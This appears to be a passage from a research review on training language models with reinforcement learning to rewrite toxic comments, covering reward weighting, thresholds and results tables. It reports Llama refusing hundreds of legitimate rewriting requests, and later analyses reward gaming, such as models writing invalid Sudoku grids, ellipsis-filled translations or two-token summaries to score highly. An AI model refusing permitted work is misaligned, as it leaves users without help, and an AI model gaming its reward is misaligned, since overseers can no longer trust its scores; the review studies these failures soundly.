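SmurfCat ranked first on average J across the nine languages and second with human raters. In English, it fell from first on J to eighth under human evaluation, where its joint score was 0.832. This is probably because the team picked the best of several candidates from its model using the STA and SIM models, which also produced the automatic score. Dementieva and colleagues warn that the public leaderboard encouraged some teams to optimise for the metrics. Human raters ranked a prompted Llama 3 first overall, after its team had removed the model's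 tendency to refuse requests to rewrite toxic comments.

SmurfCat's model became a baseline the following year. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) gives it an average J of 0.675 on the nine original languages under the revised measures, and only four teams beat that. The best reached 0.685 with a fine-tuned and prompted Gemma 3, and two of the other three used mT0-XL themselves. None of the team descriptions mentions reinforcement learning for the rewriting task.

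The 2025 organisers replaced human raters with language models. They fine-tuned a Llama model on earlier human ratings to score toxicity and similarity. On the nine original languages, a prompted DeepSeek model ranked first by these scores, at 0.812, compared with 0.768 for SmurfCat's model. For fluency, no language model's scores reached a correlation of 0.35 with human ratings in any language, and the organisers considered none of the models suitable. Fine-tuning didn't help, because more than 90% of the human fluency labels were positive and the models learned to label everything fluent.

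## Rewriting toxic comments with a reward that adds similarity to the original

Najafi and colleagues rewarded their model only for non-toxicity. In 2025, Yu and colleagues trained two open models, Llama 3.1 (eight billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (seven billion), with a reward that sums the rewrite's non-toxicity score and its similarity to the toxic comment. Their models' rewrites pass a toxicity classifier more often than those from models trained only on human examples, and they keep about as much of the original. But the reward has no term for fluency, and the fluency score fell on the main test.

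### Training on a fifth of the pairs

Training starts with SFT on ParaDetox's pairs of toxic sentences and human rewrites. Yu and colleagues drew 20% of the training pairs at random (2,186) and dropped those with a similarity below 0.5, which left 2,011. They kept the sample small because GRPO learns from differences between a model's outputs, and a model that has memorised the right answers writes much the same thing every time.

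GRPO then uses all the toxic sentences in the training set, without their human rewrites. For each sentence s the model writes four candidates, and each candidate o earns the reward

R(s, o) = λ · NonToxic(o) + Sim(s, o)

NonToxic is the probability a BERT classifier assigns to the label "non-toxic", and Sim is the cosine similarity between the two sentences, computed with a small language model. The weight λ is 5 in the final version. A KL penalty keeps the policy near the SFT model.

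The test used a different toxicity classifier and similarity model from those in the reward, which gives some protection against counting gains that exist only on the reward models.

### Which rewrite wins at which weight

Take the comment "This idiot mayor wrecked the bus service" and three possible outputs, with invented scores.

| Output | NonToxic | Sim |
|---|---|---|
| This idiot mayor wrecked the bus service. | 0.05 | 1.00 |
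| This mayor wrecked the bus service. | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Thank you for your comment. | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The copy scores higher than the faithful rewrite if 0.05λ + 1.00 > 0.95λ + 0.80, which means a weight λ below about 0.22. The off-topic reply scores higher than the faithful rewrite if λ + 0.10 > 0.95λ + 0.80, which means λ above 14. The faithful rewrite scores highest for any λ between these two values, so 5 looks safe.

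The reward is more likely to favor an off-topic reply when the complaint itself is harsh. Suppose the rewrite is "This mayor is incompetent and wrecked the bus service", and it scores only 0.60 for non-toxicity and 0.80 for similarity. The off-topic reply now gets a higher reward at any λ above 1.75. With λ at 5, its reward is 5.10, compared with 3.80 for the harsh rewrite.

A vague rewrite also starts to outscore a faithful one at a lower λ than an irrelevant rewrite does. "There have been changes to the bus service" might score 0.99 for non-toxicity and 0.55 for similarity. It beats even the inoffensive faithful rewrite once λ exceeds 6.25, and at a λ of 5 it is 0.05 behind. At that λ, 0.01 of extra non-toxicity makes up for 0.05 of lost similarity.

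### Advantages within a group of four

GRPO turns these rewards into advantages by normalising them within the group. With a group mean of 3.93 and a standard deviation of 1.93, the advantages are:

| Candidate | Reward, λ = 5 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 5.55 | +0.84 |
| Off-topic | 5.10 | +0.61 |
| Faithful but harsh | 3.80 | −0.06 |
| Copy | 1.25 | −1.38 |

In this group, training makes the off-topic reply more likely because its reward only has to exceed the group's average. As the copies disappear, the average rises and the off-topic reply loses its advantage, unless the other replies are harsh rewrites.

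Now suppose that all four candidates have a non-toxicity of 0.99 and similarities of 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83. The rewards hardly differ, but dividing by their small standard deviation gives advantages from −1.16 to +1.16. Similarity alone now determines the differences in advantage, although λ is still 5.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) derive the general rule in *MO-GRPO*. If the weighted components of a summed reward are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the total. In a group where non-toxicity has a standard deviation of 0.4 and similarity 0.1, weighting non-toxicity by a λ of 5 gives it a correlation of 0.999 and similarity 0.05. If the standard deviation of non-toxicity is only 0.01, the correlations are 0.45 and 0.89. So Yu and colleagues' reward mostly trains the model for non-toxicity at first, and for similarity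 to the original once the rewrites are clean.

Ichihara and colleagues also show that adding rewards together can fail badly. They trained a small Llama model to translate English into easy Japanese, using the sum of a reward for accuracy and a reward for readability. Readability varied more than accuracy, and the model learned to answer in English, which scored 0.99 for readability because it contains no difficult Japanese words.

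Their remedy is to normalise each reward separately before adding them up. Several papers from 2026 also recommend this. One of them, *BalCapRL*, points out that summing first makes different trade-offs with the same total impossible to tell apart. But separate normalisation has a drawback for detoxification. If four candidates score 0.991 to 0.994 for non-toxicity, it turns those meaningless differences into full-sized advantages, whereas they would have little effect in the plain sum.

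### Results on ParaDetox

Yu and colleagues tested on 671 sentences, with the four measures from ParaDetox.

| | STA | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 95.53 | 77.33 | 88.23 | 65.36 |
| Llama, SFT on all pairs | 86.14 | 83.12 | 93.14 | 65.36 |
| Llama, SFT on a fifth, then GRPO | 95.98 | 82.39 | 88.38 | 69.61 |
| Qwen, SFT on all pairs | 90.31 | 83.05 | 90.16 | 66.94 |
| Qwen, SFT on a fifth, then GRPO | 93.74 | 83.93 | 87.33 | 68.26 |

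For Llama, GRPO produces 66 more rewrites that pass the toxicity classifier than SFT on all the pairs does, with nearly the same similarity. The fluency classifier rejects 78 rewrites with GRPO and 46 with SFT, a difference of about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Yu and colleagues write in their results that the method does not compromise fluency, but they concede in their limitations that it reduces fluency slightly.

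The similarity term is a likely cause of the drop in fluency. Online comments are full of missing words and loose grammar, and fixing them makes a rewrite less similar to the original. Once all the candidates are non-toxic, a small gain in similarity produces a large advantage, so the policy may learn to leave the mistakes in. Qwen's results fit this explanation, since its similarity rose slightly and its fluency fell. Llama's similarity did not rise, so the similarity term can't be the only cause.

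The table also has no row for the model after SFT on a fifth of the pairs and before GRPO. Some of the difference between the two recipes it compares could come from the smaller set of examples.

### The test of different weights

In an appendix, Yu and colleagues trained Llama with four values of λ.

| | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 5 | λ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STA | 92.85 | 94.34 | 95.98 | 95.23 |
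| SIM | 84.54 | 83.99 | 82.39 | 82.62 |
| FL | 85.54 | 85.54 | 88.38 | 85.84 |
| J | 67.23 | 67.52 | 69.61 | 67.26 |

Raising the weight from 1 to 5 increases non-toxicity and reduces similarity, as expected, but the loss in similarity is small relative to the gain in non-toxicity. Performance does not collapse at 7, even though vague rewrites would earn the higher reward at that weight under the invented scores above. This is probably because the SFT model writes few vague or off-topic candidates, and GRPO can only reinforce what the model samples. ParaDetox also helps, because deleting a word or two is usually enough to detoxify its sentences.

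The setting λ = 5 leads mostly because of fluency, which λ does not control. Compared with λ = 3, non-toxicity is 1.6 points higher, similarity 1.6 lower and fluency 2.8 higher. The lead looks like chance, and another test by Yu and colleagues suggests how much scores can vary by chance. J was 67.61 with no filter on the SFT pairs, 64.53 with a filter that removed 92 poor pairs, and 69.61 with a stricter one that removed 175. They attribute the low middle score to noisy pairs, but the unfiltered set contains all of those pairs and more. Variation between training runs is a simpler explanation, and it would have to be around three points.

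The figures for λ = 5 match the main results exactly, so these tests used the same 671 sentences. Across the eight other settings of λ, filter and SFT sample size, J averages 67.1. If Yu and colleagues chose the final settings from these tables, that average is a fairer estimate of the recipe's performance than 69.61. It is above the 65.36 that Llama scored with SFT on all the pairs, but below the 67.83 of the model released with ParaDetox. The claim of data efficiency is better supported, since SFT on only a tenth of the pairs, followed by GRPO, reached 68.54.

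### Refusals

Chatbots such as Llama have already been trained to refuse to handle abusive text. When asked to rewrite the 671 sentences without further training, Llama refused 278 times, or 213 times with five examples in the prompt. Yu and colleagues counted each refusal as a failed rewrite, with an STA and a J of 0, but left refusals out of the averages for similarity and fluency.

| Llama | Refusals | STA | SIM | FL | J |
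|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 278 | 58.27 | 52.44 | 98.98 | 30.16 |
| GRPO without SFT | 99 | 78.09 | 70.24 | 96.86 | 52.73 |
| SFT, then GRPO | none reported | 94.78 | 82.32 | 87.18 | 67.61 |

Llama's STA of 58.27 is low almost entirely because the model refused to rewrite many sentences. It rewrote 393, and 391 of those passed the classifier. With GRPO alone it rewrote 572, and 524 passed. The pass rate among rewrites fell from 99% to 92%, but the overall score rose by 20 points because the model answered more often. It may also have begun to answer the harder cases.

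In practice, the off-topic reply is a refusal such as "I can't help with that," which is completely non-toxic but has almost no similarity to the comment, say 0.05. If non-toxicity were the only reward, with the same weight, the refusal would score 5.00 and the faithful rewrite 4.75. With the similarity term added, the refusal scores 5.05 and the rewrite 5.55. GRPO enlarges this small margin, so it is enough as long as at least one of the four candidates is a proper rewrite. If all four are refusals with the same reward, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that comment, which may be why 99 refusals remained.

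SFT solves the problem more directly by giving the model examples of the task. Counting every refusal as a failure is fair on this test because a person managed to rewrite each sentence, though it would be less fair on comments that contain only abuse.

### Comments from other datasets

Yu and colleagues also tested the trained models on a public Hugging Face dataset and on data from DetoxLLM, an earlier project that used ChatGPT to produce its rewrites.

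| | J, SFT on all pairs | J, SFT and GRPO | FL, SFT on all pairs | FL, SFT and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetoxLLM, Llama | 44.47 | 51.34 | 91.38 | 88.25 |
| DetoxLLM, Qwen | 40.57 | 51.94 | 86.95 | 90.34 |
| Hugging Face, Llama | 68.73 | 72.65 | 96.40 | 96.20 |
| Hugging Face, Qwen | 65.60 | 71.39 | 94.00 | 94.00 |

J rises by 4 to 11 points in all four comparisons, and three of these gains are larger than either gain on ParaDetox. These results are the best evidence for the method. Fluency does not consistently fall in these comparisons, so the drop in fluency on ParaDetox may not be a general effect of the reward.

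Yu and colleagues conclude that supervised training memorises and reinforcement learning generalises. This conclusion is uncertain without the missing row, because a model that has seen fewer ParaDetox examples might cope better with unfamiliar comments even without GRPO. They report that the trained models still struggle with web addresses, usernames, emojis and implied insults.

### Why the human rewrites score lower

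Yu and colleagues write that their method outperforms human annotators on all four measures, but this is true only for Llama. Out of 671 sentences, Llama beats the human rewrites by three on toxicity and by one on fluency. Its J is 6.5% higher than the human score, and nearly all of that lead comes from similarity, where it also scores 6.5% higher.

The claim to have outperformed people therefore rests on staying closer to the wording of a toxic comment, which the reward directly encouraged. Yu and colleagues had no human raters, so they didn't test whether readers would agree. An earlier study with a similar reward, *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback* (Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues, 2024), did use human raters. It used PPO to rewrite online arguments that were abusive, overwrought or unclear. The reward was a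 weighted average of similarity to the original and a classifier's score for appropriateness, minus a KL penalty, and the researchers tried several weightings. They also paid five people to rewrite the 225 test arguments.

The automatic composite in the table is the geometric mean of appropriateness, similarity and the inverse of perplexity. Raters scored meaning preservation from 1 to 5 and ranked six versions of each argument by comparing them in pairs.

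| | Automatic composite | Automatic similarity | Rated similarity | Average rank of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 0.175 | 0.391 | 3.48 | 3.18 |
| Equal weights | 0.237 | 0.471 | 3.38 | 4.01 |
| Appropriateness only | 0.225 | 0.253 | 2.65 | 1.89 |

The model with equal weights scored well above people on the composite score J, but raters ranked it below them. Most of its lead comes from perplexity, which rewards predictable text. The model also scored higher on automatic similarity, although raters thought that people had preserved the meaning slightly better.

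The last row weakens the case for a similarity term. Raters liked the model trained without one best, even though they could tell that it kept less of the meaning. In a few cases they complained that a rewrite had reversed or neutralised the writer's position, for instance by turning "not" into "is". But the raters judged the rewrites as readers. The people who wrote the comments might rank them differently, since they may care more about keeping their opinions intact.

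Comparing outputs with a human rewrite as well can avoid penalising people for rewording. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) describes the J score for that year's shared task, which gives similarity to the human version a weight of 0.6 and similarity to the toxic input a weight of 0.4. Using this score as a reward would require a human rewrite for every training sentence, which is the expense Yu and colleagues wanted to avoid.

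### Sums, products and thresholds

A weighted sum lets a high score on one quality offset a low score on another. It is still a common choice. For example, *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* (2026) adds a similarity reward to two style rewards. A product, like the one in J, is near zero if either factor is near zero. A threshold rules out any output whose similarity is too low, whatever its other scores.

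Wang (2026), in *AMEND*, uses thresholds to choose between finished rewrites. A small Qwen model writes three versions of a comment under different instructions: edit as little as possible, change the tone, or paraphrase. The same model, with other instructions, then scores each version for toxicity T, preservation of meaning S and fluency F. Only versions with an S of at least 0.72 and an F of at least 0.70 stay in the running, and among these the system picks the highest value of

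U = 0.55 · (1 − T) + 0.30 · S + 0.15 · F

If no version qualifies, the system accepts none of them. Nothing here is reinforcement learning, since the model's parameters never change.

The table applies the three rules to the rewrites of the comment about the mayor, with fluency set to 1 for all of them.

| | Sum, λ = 5 | Product | U | Passes the thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 5.55 | 0.76 | 0.91 | Yes |
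| Faithful but harsh | 3.80 | 0.48 | 0.72 | Yes |
| Vague | 5.50 | 0.54 | 0.86 | No |
| Off-topic | 5.10 | 0.10 | 0.73 | No |
| Copy | 1.25 | 0.05 | 0.48 | Yes |

The product handles the extremes without a λ, but it still ranks the vague rewrite above the harsh one. Without the thresholds, Wang's formula would rank the off-topic reply just above the harsh rewrite, because its weights are equivalent to a λ of 1.83. With the thresholds, it ranks the faithful rewrite first, then the harsh rewrite, then the copy.

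The argument for AMEND is stronger than the evidence. On 100 ParaDetox sentences, choosing among three versions gave a joint score of 0.589, compared with 0.539 for the best single instruction. On another 100 sentences, a revised system that makes at most one targeted repair scored 0.660, while the original system, which allows up to three rounds, scored 0.611. No run kept the three versions but removed the thresholds, so the results show that having a choice of versions helps, but not whether the rule for choosing does. The joint score counts a rewrite as clean if it contains no word from a list, and Wang selected test sentences that contained words from that list. The score measures meaning by word overlap with the human rewrite, and there were no human raters.

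Human rewrites average 77 for SIM on Yu and colleagues' test, so a similarity cutoff of 72 on that scale would probably reject many of them. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025) describes a system that puts the threshold on toxicity instead, sending a rewrite back for another attempt if it scores above 0.5. This guards against leftover insults, but each further attempt could lose the comment's point.

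### Thresholds as rewards

Thresholds can also be part of the reward. *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026) does this for synthetic speech, where the reward is zero if too many words are wrong and otherwise depends mainly on style. In GRPO, such a rule makes early training less efficient, because when every candidate in a group fails, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that group.

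A gentler version keeps similarity in the reward throughout and makes only the non-toxicity part conditional:

R = Sim + λ · NonToxic if Sim ≥ 0.72, and R = Sim otherwise

With λ at 5, the faithful rewrite gets a reward of 5.55, the harsh one 3.80, the copy 1.25, the vague one 0.55 and the off-topic reply 0.10. Failed candidates still get different rewards, so the policy can learn to get closer to the threshold.

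*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested a conditional reward of this type on mathematics problems, where the aim was correct answers that were also short. Cutting the weight on shortness by a quarter or a half barely changed how often answers ran too long. Rewarding shortness only when the answer was correct, with each reward normalised separately, raised accuracy on a hard test from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of answers over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. None of this work covers toxic comments, for which the conditional reward remains untested.

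A developer could also set a target and have the weight adjusted during training to meet it. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, raise the weight on a constraint while violations exceed a chosen rate and lower it when violations fall below that rate. They tested the method on a grid game, simulated driving and mathematics. For rewriting, the target might be that no more than 5% of outputs have a similarity under 0.72.

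The closest test of rewriting is *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth, 2026), which trained Llama 3.1 with GRPO to suggest separate edits to an argument. Each edit has to pass three checks: the sentence must keep a similarity of at least 0.6757 to the original, its grammar must not get worse, and the pattern of deletions and additions must resemble human editing. The reward combines the share of edits that pass with the appropriateness of the argument after only the passing edits are applied. The researchers then removed the checks in turn.

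| | Edits that pass on similarity | On fluency | On pattern | Arguments made appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 82% | 66% | 93% | 40% |
| All three checks | 92% | 76% | 94% | 42% |
| No similarity check | 70% | 77% | 94% | 67% |
| No fluency check | 95% | 35% | 98% | 76% |
| No pattern check | 93% | 84% | 89% | 43% |
| Appropriateness only | 66% | 49% | 90% | 90% |

Each time they left out a check, the quality it covered was lower than in the untrained model. Fluency fell most, from 66% to 35%, even though similarity was at 95%. This makes it more plausible that the missing fluency term caused the loss in Yu and colleagues' main result.

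The thresholds also made the editing less effective. With all three in place, one round of editing made 42% of the arguments appropriate, hardly more than before training, compared with 90% for the model without any thresholds. The same classifiers supplied both the reward and these scores. Ziegenbein and colleagues recovered part of the difference by feeding the model its own output, which raised the figure to 66% after 11 rounds.

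The checks apply to one round at a time, however, so small changes add up. Over the 11 rounds, the similarity between the whole argument and its original fell from 0.74 to 0.50, though individual edits still passed the similarity check nearly as often as at the start. Three raters compared the results for 100 arguments with earlier versions and with a model from the 2024 study, and the version after 11 rounds came first in 82% of cases. The raters were again outsiders rather than the people who had written the arguments.

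## How a toxicity reward can be gamed

Reward gaming occurs when the measured reward rises but people judge the text to be worse. For example, when Ziegenbein and colleagues removed the check on one quality from their reward, that quality fell below the untrained model's. Most evidence of reward gaming in work on detoxification is incidental, such as a few odd samples or a drop in a secondary measure.

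In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) deliberately induced gaming by training small models with rewards for valid Sudokus, correct translations and faithful summaries. None of these rewards was a toxicity classifier, so the results can only suggest what a toxicity reward would do. They trace gaming to wrong labels, accidental correlations in the data, and kinds of text that the data doesn't cover.

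### Five hundred wrong labels

Pang and colleagues turned Sudoku into a writing task. The model gets the first 36 to 80 digits of a solved grid, row by row, and has to write the rest. A grid is either valid or not, so they could count failures exactly.

For the reward, the researchers trained a small classifier on a million grids, half of them labeled "valid". Among the grids with that label, they planted 500 invalid ones (0.05% of the data), which were the only grids that ended in 7. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on held-out grids, but that test could not reveal the problem because the held-out grids came from the same data, so accepting an invalid grid that ended in 7 counted as correct. When the researchers tried 1,000 new invalid grids ending in 7, the classifier accepted all of them.

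They then trained a model on this reward. About 85% of its outputs ended in 7 and the average reward rose above 0.8, but fewer than 15% were valid at any point in training. A model that imitated the half-million "valid" grids, including the wrong ones, succeeded 74.7% of the time. Imitation reproduces a rare mistake about as often as it occurs in the data, here once in a thousand grids, whereas reinforcement learning makes it common because an invalid grid that ends in 7 is easy to write and scores as well as a solved one.

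The training included a KL penalty, but Pang and colleagues chose the β with the highest validation reward in order to demonstrate gaming. A drift limit would have to be tight to prevent this failure. If a policy raises the share of grids ending in 7 from 0.1% to 85% and changes nothing else, its divergence is

0.85 · log(0.85/0.001) + 0.15 · log(0.15/0.999) ≈ 5.4 nats

Faal and colleagues' target for their detoxified GPT-2 was 18.

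Toxicity labels also have systematic errors, such as those on African American English. A closer parallel to the planted grids is abuse that raters fail to recognise and so label as harmless. In Civil Comments, 0.05% of the data would be about 900 comments.

### Translations full of ellipses

In an example of the second mechanism, Pang and colleagues trained a model to translate Chinese into English. They rewarded each token according to a classifier's prediction of whether it was free of error. The classifier had learned from machine translations in which experts had marked the errors.

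The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as error-free, presumably because punctuation in translations is seldom wrong. The token rewards were added together, so each extra ellipsis added almost a full point. During training the model used ellipses more and more, until over three quarters of its translations contained one. BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, was 23.1 before reinforcement learning and never exceeded 21.0 afterwards.

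In another run the model kept using the word "conduct", which is rare in the data and nearly always error-free there. It changed a sentence about countries reporting evidence of the Zika virus to say that they were able to "conduct the evidence". In a third run it favoured "in accordance with". Pang and colleagues suspect that if they blocked these phrases, the model would switch to others that are harder to notice.

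The best-known correlation in toxicity labels is between identity words and abuse, which gives a policy words to avoid rather than words to use. There may also be counterparts to the ellipsis, words that hardly ever occur in toxic comments. The mentions of budgets and projects in Faal and colleagues' samples could be an example, though nobody has tested this.

### Summaries of two tokens

The third experiment trained a summariser that had to be faithful to several articles at once. The reward came from a faithfulness classifier with 79% accuracy. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens, so there were no labels for anything shorter. After training, more than 90% of the summariser's outputs had two tokens or fewer.

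An almost empty summary contradicts nothing in the articles, so the classifier is arguably right to accept it. In the Sudoku failure, by contrast, the classifier was plainly wrong about what it was supposed to measure. Both kinds of failure can occur in detoxification. A string such as "cour cour cour" contains no insult, so even a perfect toxicity classifier would accept it. Better toxicity labels would therefore not remove the incentive to produce such strings, but a reward term for fluency or similarity might.

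### What toxicity rewards have produced so far

| Failure | Why it could earn a high reward | Evidence under a toxicity reward |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Labelled comments rarely contain loops | Observed without a KL penalty, in a few samples |
| Avoiding identity words | The words go with toxic labels | Predicted; observed with other detoxification methods |
| Refusals | A refusal offends nobody | Predicted; the known refusals predate the training |
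| Near-empty output | There is little room for an insult | Predicted |
| Change of topic | The reward ignores the input | Observed in a chatbot; a few samples elsewhere |
| Hostility in polite words | Raters and classifiers overlook it | Predicted |

The clearest example is repetition. Four of the five samples from Faal and colleagues' GPT-2, trained without a penalty, ended in loops. But a penalty may not always be enough. Pang and colleagues also trained a translation model with a KL penalty, using BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, as the reward. Only 58 of the 247,157 translations used to train BLEURT were highly repetitive, meaning that more than 40% of their three-token sequences were repeats. When the translation model was given long passages, its highly repetitive outputs had an average BLEURT of 42.7, compared with 42.3 for outputs with little repetition. The reward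 didn't discourage loops, and they became more frequent during training, even with a large β. Loops can also appear without reinforcement learning. *Adaptive Detoxification* (2025) prints a meaningless cycle of characters from a model detoxified by fine-tuning.

Refusals are harder to attribute to training, because Llama already refused many rewriting requests before Yu and colleagues trained it. The closest thing to a learned refusal is the stock reply of Villate-Castillo and colleagues' chatbot, which both changes the topic and evades the prompt.

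Polite hostility is the failure that the usual tests detect least well, since most of them rely on classifiers that miss the same text. *Harder to Defend* (2026) gives evidence that training against a toxicity classifier can find toxic text that the classifier misses. Ordinary detoxification doesn't reward hostility itself. It gives hostile and friendly text the same reward if they have the same score, so it doesn't push a policy toward either. Suppose 10% of a model's texts are openly abusive, 2% are hostile but polite, and the rest are harmless. If training removes only the open abuse and keeps the ratio of polite hostility to harmless text the same, polite hostility rises slightly, to 2.2%.

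### How far is too far

Gaming usually gets worse as training continues. In Gao and colleagues' simulation, the reward kept rising even after the true score, as judged by their large reward model, had begun to fall. They fitted a curve to the true score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain under reinforcement learning is

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its training data. (This b has nothing to do with the β of the KL penalty.) At the peak the derivative is zero:

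a − b · log d − b = 0, so d* = exp(a/b − 1)

Substituting d* back in gives a peak gain of b · d*. At a distance of c · d*, the gain is the peak multiplied by c · (1 − log c), so the fitted curve has the same shape whatever a and b are.

| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Share of the best true gain |
|---|---|
| A quarter | 85% |
| Half | 95% |
| At the peak | 100% |
| Twice | 92% |
| Four times | 61% |
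| 7.4 times | 0% |
| Ten times | −48% |

If the peak were at 18 nats, a policy at 9 or 36 nats would be nearly as good, and one at 133 nats would be no better than the model before training. Moderate errors in choosing β may therefore do little harm, but large ones can undo the whole gain. The formula is only an empirical fit, though a good one, and Gao and colleagues note that it probably fails very close to the initial model.

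The 42% estimate for the public training recipe assumes independent, normally distributed errors. The fall in quality also rules out that assumption, because quality would keep rising if it held. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, which is Pang and colleagues' third mechanism.

Larger reward models and more data both raised the true score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. The true score peaked at almost the same drift for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to DPO-style training, with GPT-4's preferences as the true score.

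How far it is worth going depends on the labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and derive an upper bound on the gain:

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

K is the divergence allowed, M is the number of human comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, allowing more divergence cannot raise the bound. More comparisons raise it very slowly. When p is 1, increasing M from a thousand to a million raises the bound from 3.9σ to 5.4σ, or by 38%.

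Aouad and colleagues checked this using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best true gain rose roughly with the square root of log M, although log M fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. They selected or reweighted existing responses without training a policy. Their numbers also don't transfer directly to toxicity classifiers, which learn from ratings of single comments rather than comparisons.

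Nobody has drawn such a curve for a toxicity reward. Drawing one would require human ratings of overall quality at several points in a training run. Ratings of toxicity alone might never get worse, even if the model collapsed into gibberish, because gibberish is not toxic.

### When a proxy is safe

A *proxy* is a reward that stands in for what people really want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when improving a proxy can never make things worse. They call two rewards *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ for which

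J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the policies' average scores under the two rewards. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

This standard is hard for a language model to meet because it samples its words at random. The following example uses invented values for three possible rewrites of a rude comment.

| | True value | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful and polite | 1.0 | 1.0 |
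| Vague | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Abusive | 0 | 0 |

The proxy ranks the three texts correctly but can still rank policies incorrectly. One policy might always write the vague text, while another writes the faithful text three times in four and the abusive text otherwise. The second policy has the higher true value (0.75 against 0.2) but the lower proxy score (0.75 against 0.9). To rank these policies correctly, the proxy would have to get the differences in value between the texts right as well as their order.

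Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. If a set of policies contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy close enough to it, then two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. A language model with a length limit meets these assumptions if each possible unfinished text counts as a state. The result still holds when only policies that score close to the optimum are considered, because that set also contains an open set.

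The theorem technically doesn't apply to a real network, because a network has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, and the set of policies it can represent is too thin to contain an open set. There is no general answer to whether a proxy is safe on infinite sets of this sort. Skalse and colleagues construct one such set where a proxy is safe and another where the same proxy fails.

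For finite sets of policies, they reach the opposite conclusion, that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. Pang and colleagues omit this result when they summarise the theory as ruling out such proxies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original statement by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on one line. A set of two policies never meets this condition. If their true values differ, a proxy that isn't constant either ranks them as the true reward does, and so is equivalent to it, or reverses the ranking, and so is hackable.

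Some proxy rewards are safe, but a toxicity score is not necessarily one of them. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that cleans three equally important rooms. A reward that counts only two rooms is safe, but a reward that counts only one is not, because it ranks cleaning that room above cleaning both of the others. As a rule of thumb, a reward is safe only if the things it omits matter less, taken together, than any one thing it includes. A toxicity reward for summaries omits fluency, relevance and accuracy, which are nearly everything that makes a summary useful.

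*Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that the definition is too strict, because it accepts only proxies equivalent to the true reward up to scaling. Skalse and colleagues largely agree, and point out that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking, because training may never reach the policies that make it hackable. The standard can be relaxed by comparing fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a proxy corrected with feedback is unhackable when only two policies are compared, the one that is optimal for the corrected proxy and a reference policy. That would be enough for a developer who only wants to know that training hasn't made the model worse.

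### Fresh labels on current outputs

If the trouble is text that the labels don't cover, the obvious remedy is to collect labels for what the policy now writes, retrain the classifier and continue. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve implies if training covers the distance d in k equal steps, each with a new reward model:

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d + b · log k)

The peak of this version is k times as high, so four rounds would quadruple the best gain. That is implausible, and they warn that the formula can hold only up to some number of rounds because it assumes that a and b never change.

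Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a policy with 410 million parameters. A larger reward model again simulated the human labels. The gap between the proxy and true scores narrowed with each round, but the gains shrank after the third and some over-optimisation remained. Beyond about 200 nats, first-round policies had negative true scores, while the scores of later policies stayed positive.

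The best results came from training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds and restarting the policy from the supervised model each time. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had over-optimised. This suggests that if a policy collapses during detoxification, restarting from the supervised model is better than trying to repair the collapsed policy.

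Real labels cost more than simulated ones, and reading toxic text affected many of Welbl and colleagues' raters. Raters would also have to judge whether the text is any good. If they judge only toxicity, they will label repetitive or evasive text non-toxic, and the retrained classifier will go on accepting it.

### Several classifiers, and one held back

Combining classifiers helps if they make different mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained 25 reward models of each size for each of three tasks, fine-tuning five base models that differed only in their random seed five times each. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models with different base models each picked the best of 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time on two of the tasks. Reinforcement learning against one model made the disagreements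 larger.

Groups of five reward models produced better policies than single reward models, especially when each reward model in the group had its own base model. But they didn't eliminate gaming, because all five reward models had the same bias. Policies rewarded for factuality still wrote summaries that were too short, and policies rewarded for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. Wolf and colleagues saw little benefit from averaging small reward models from successive rounds, though combinations of larger ones did better.

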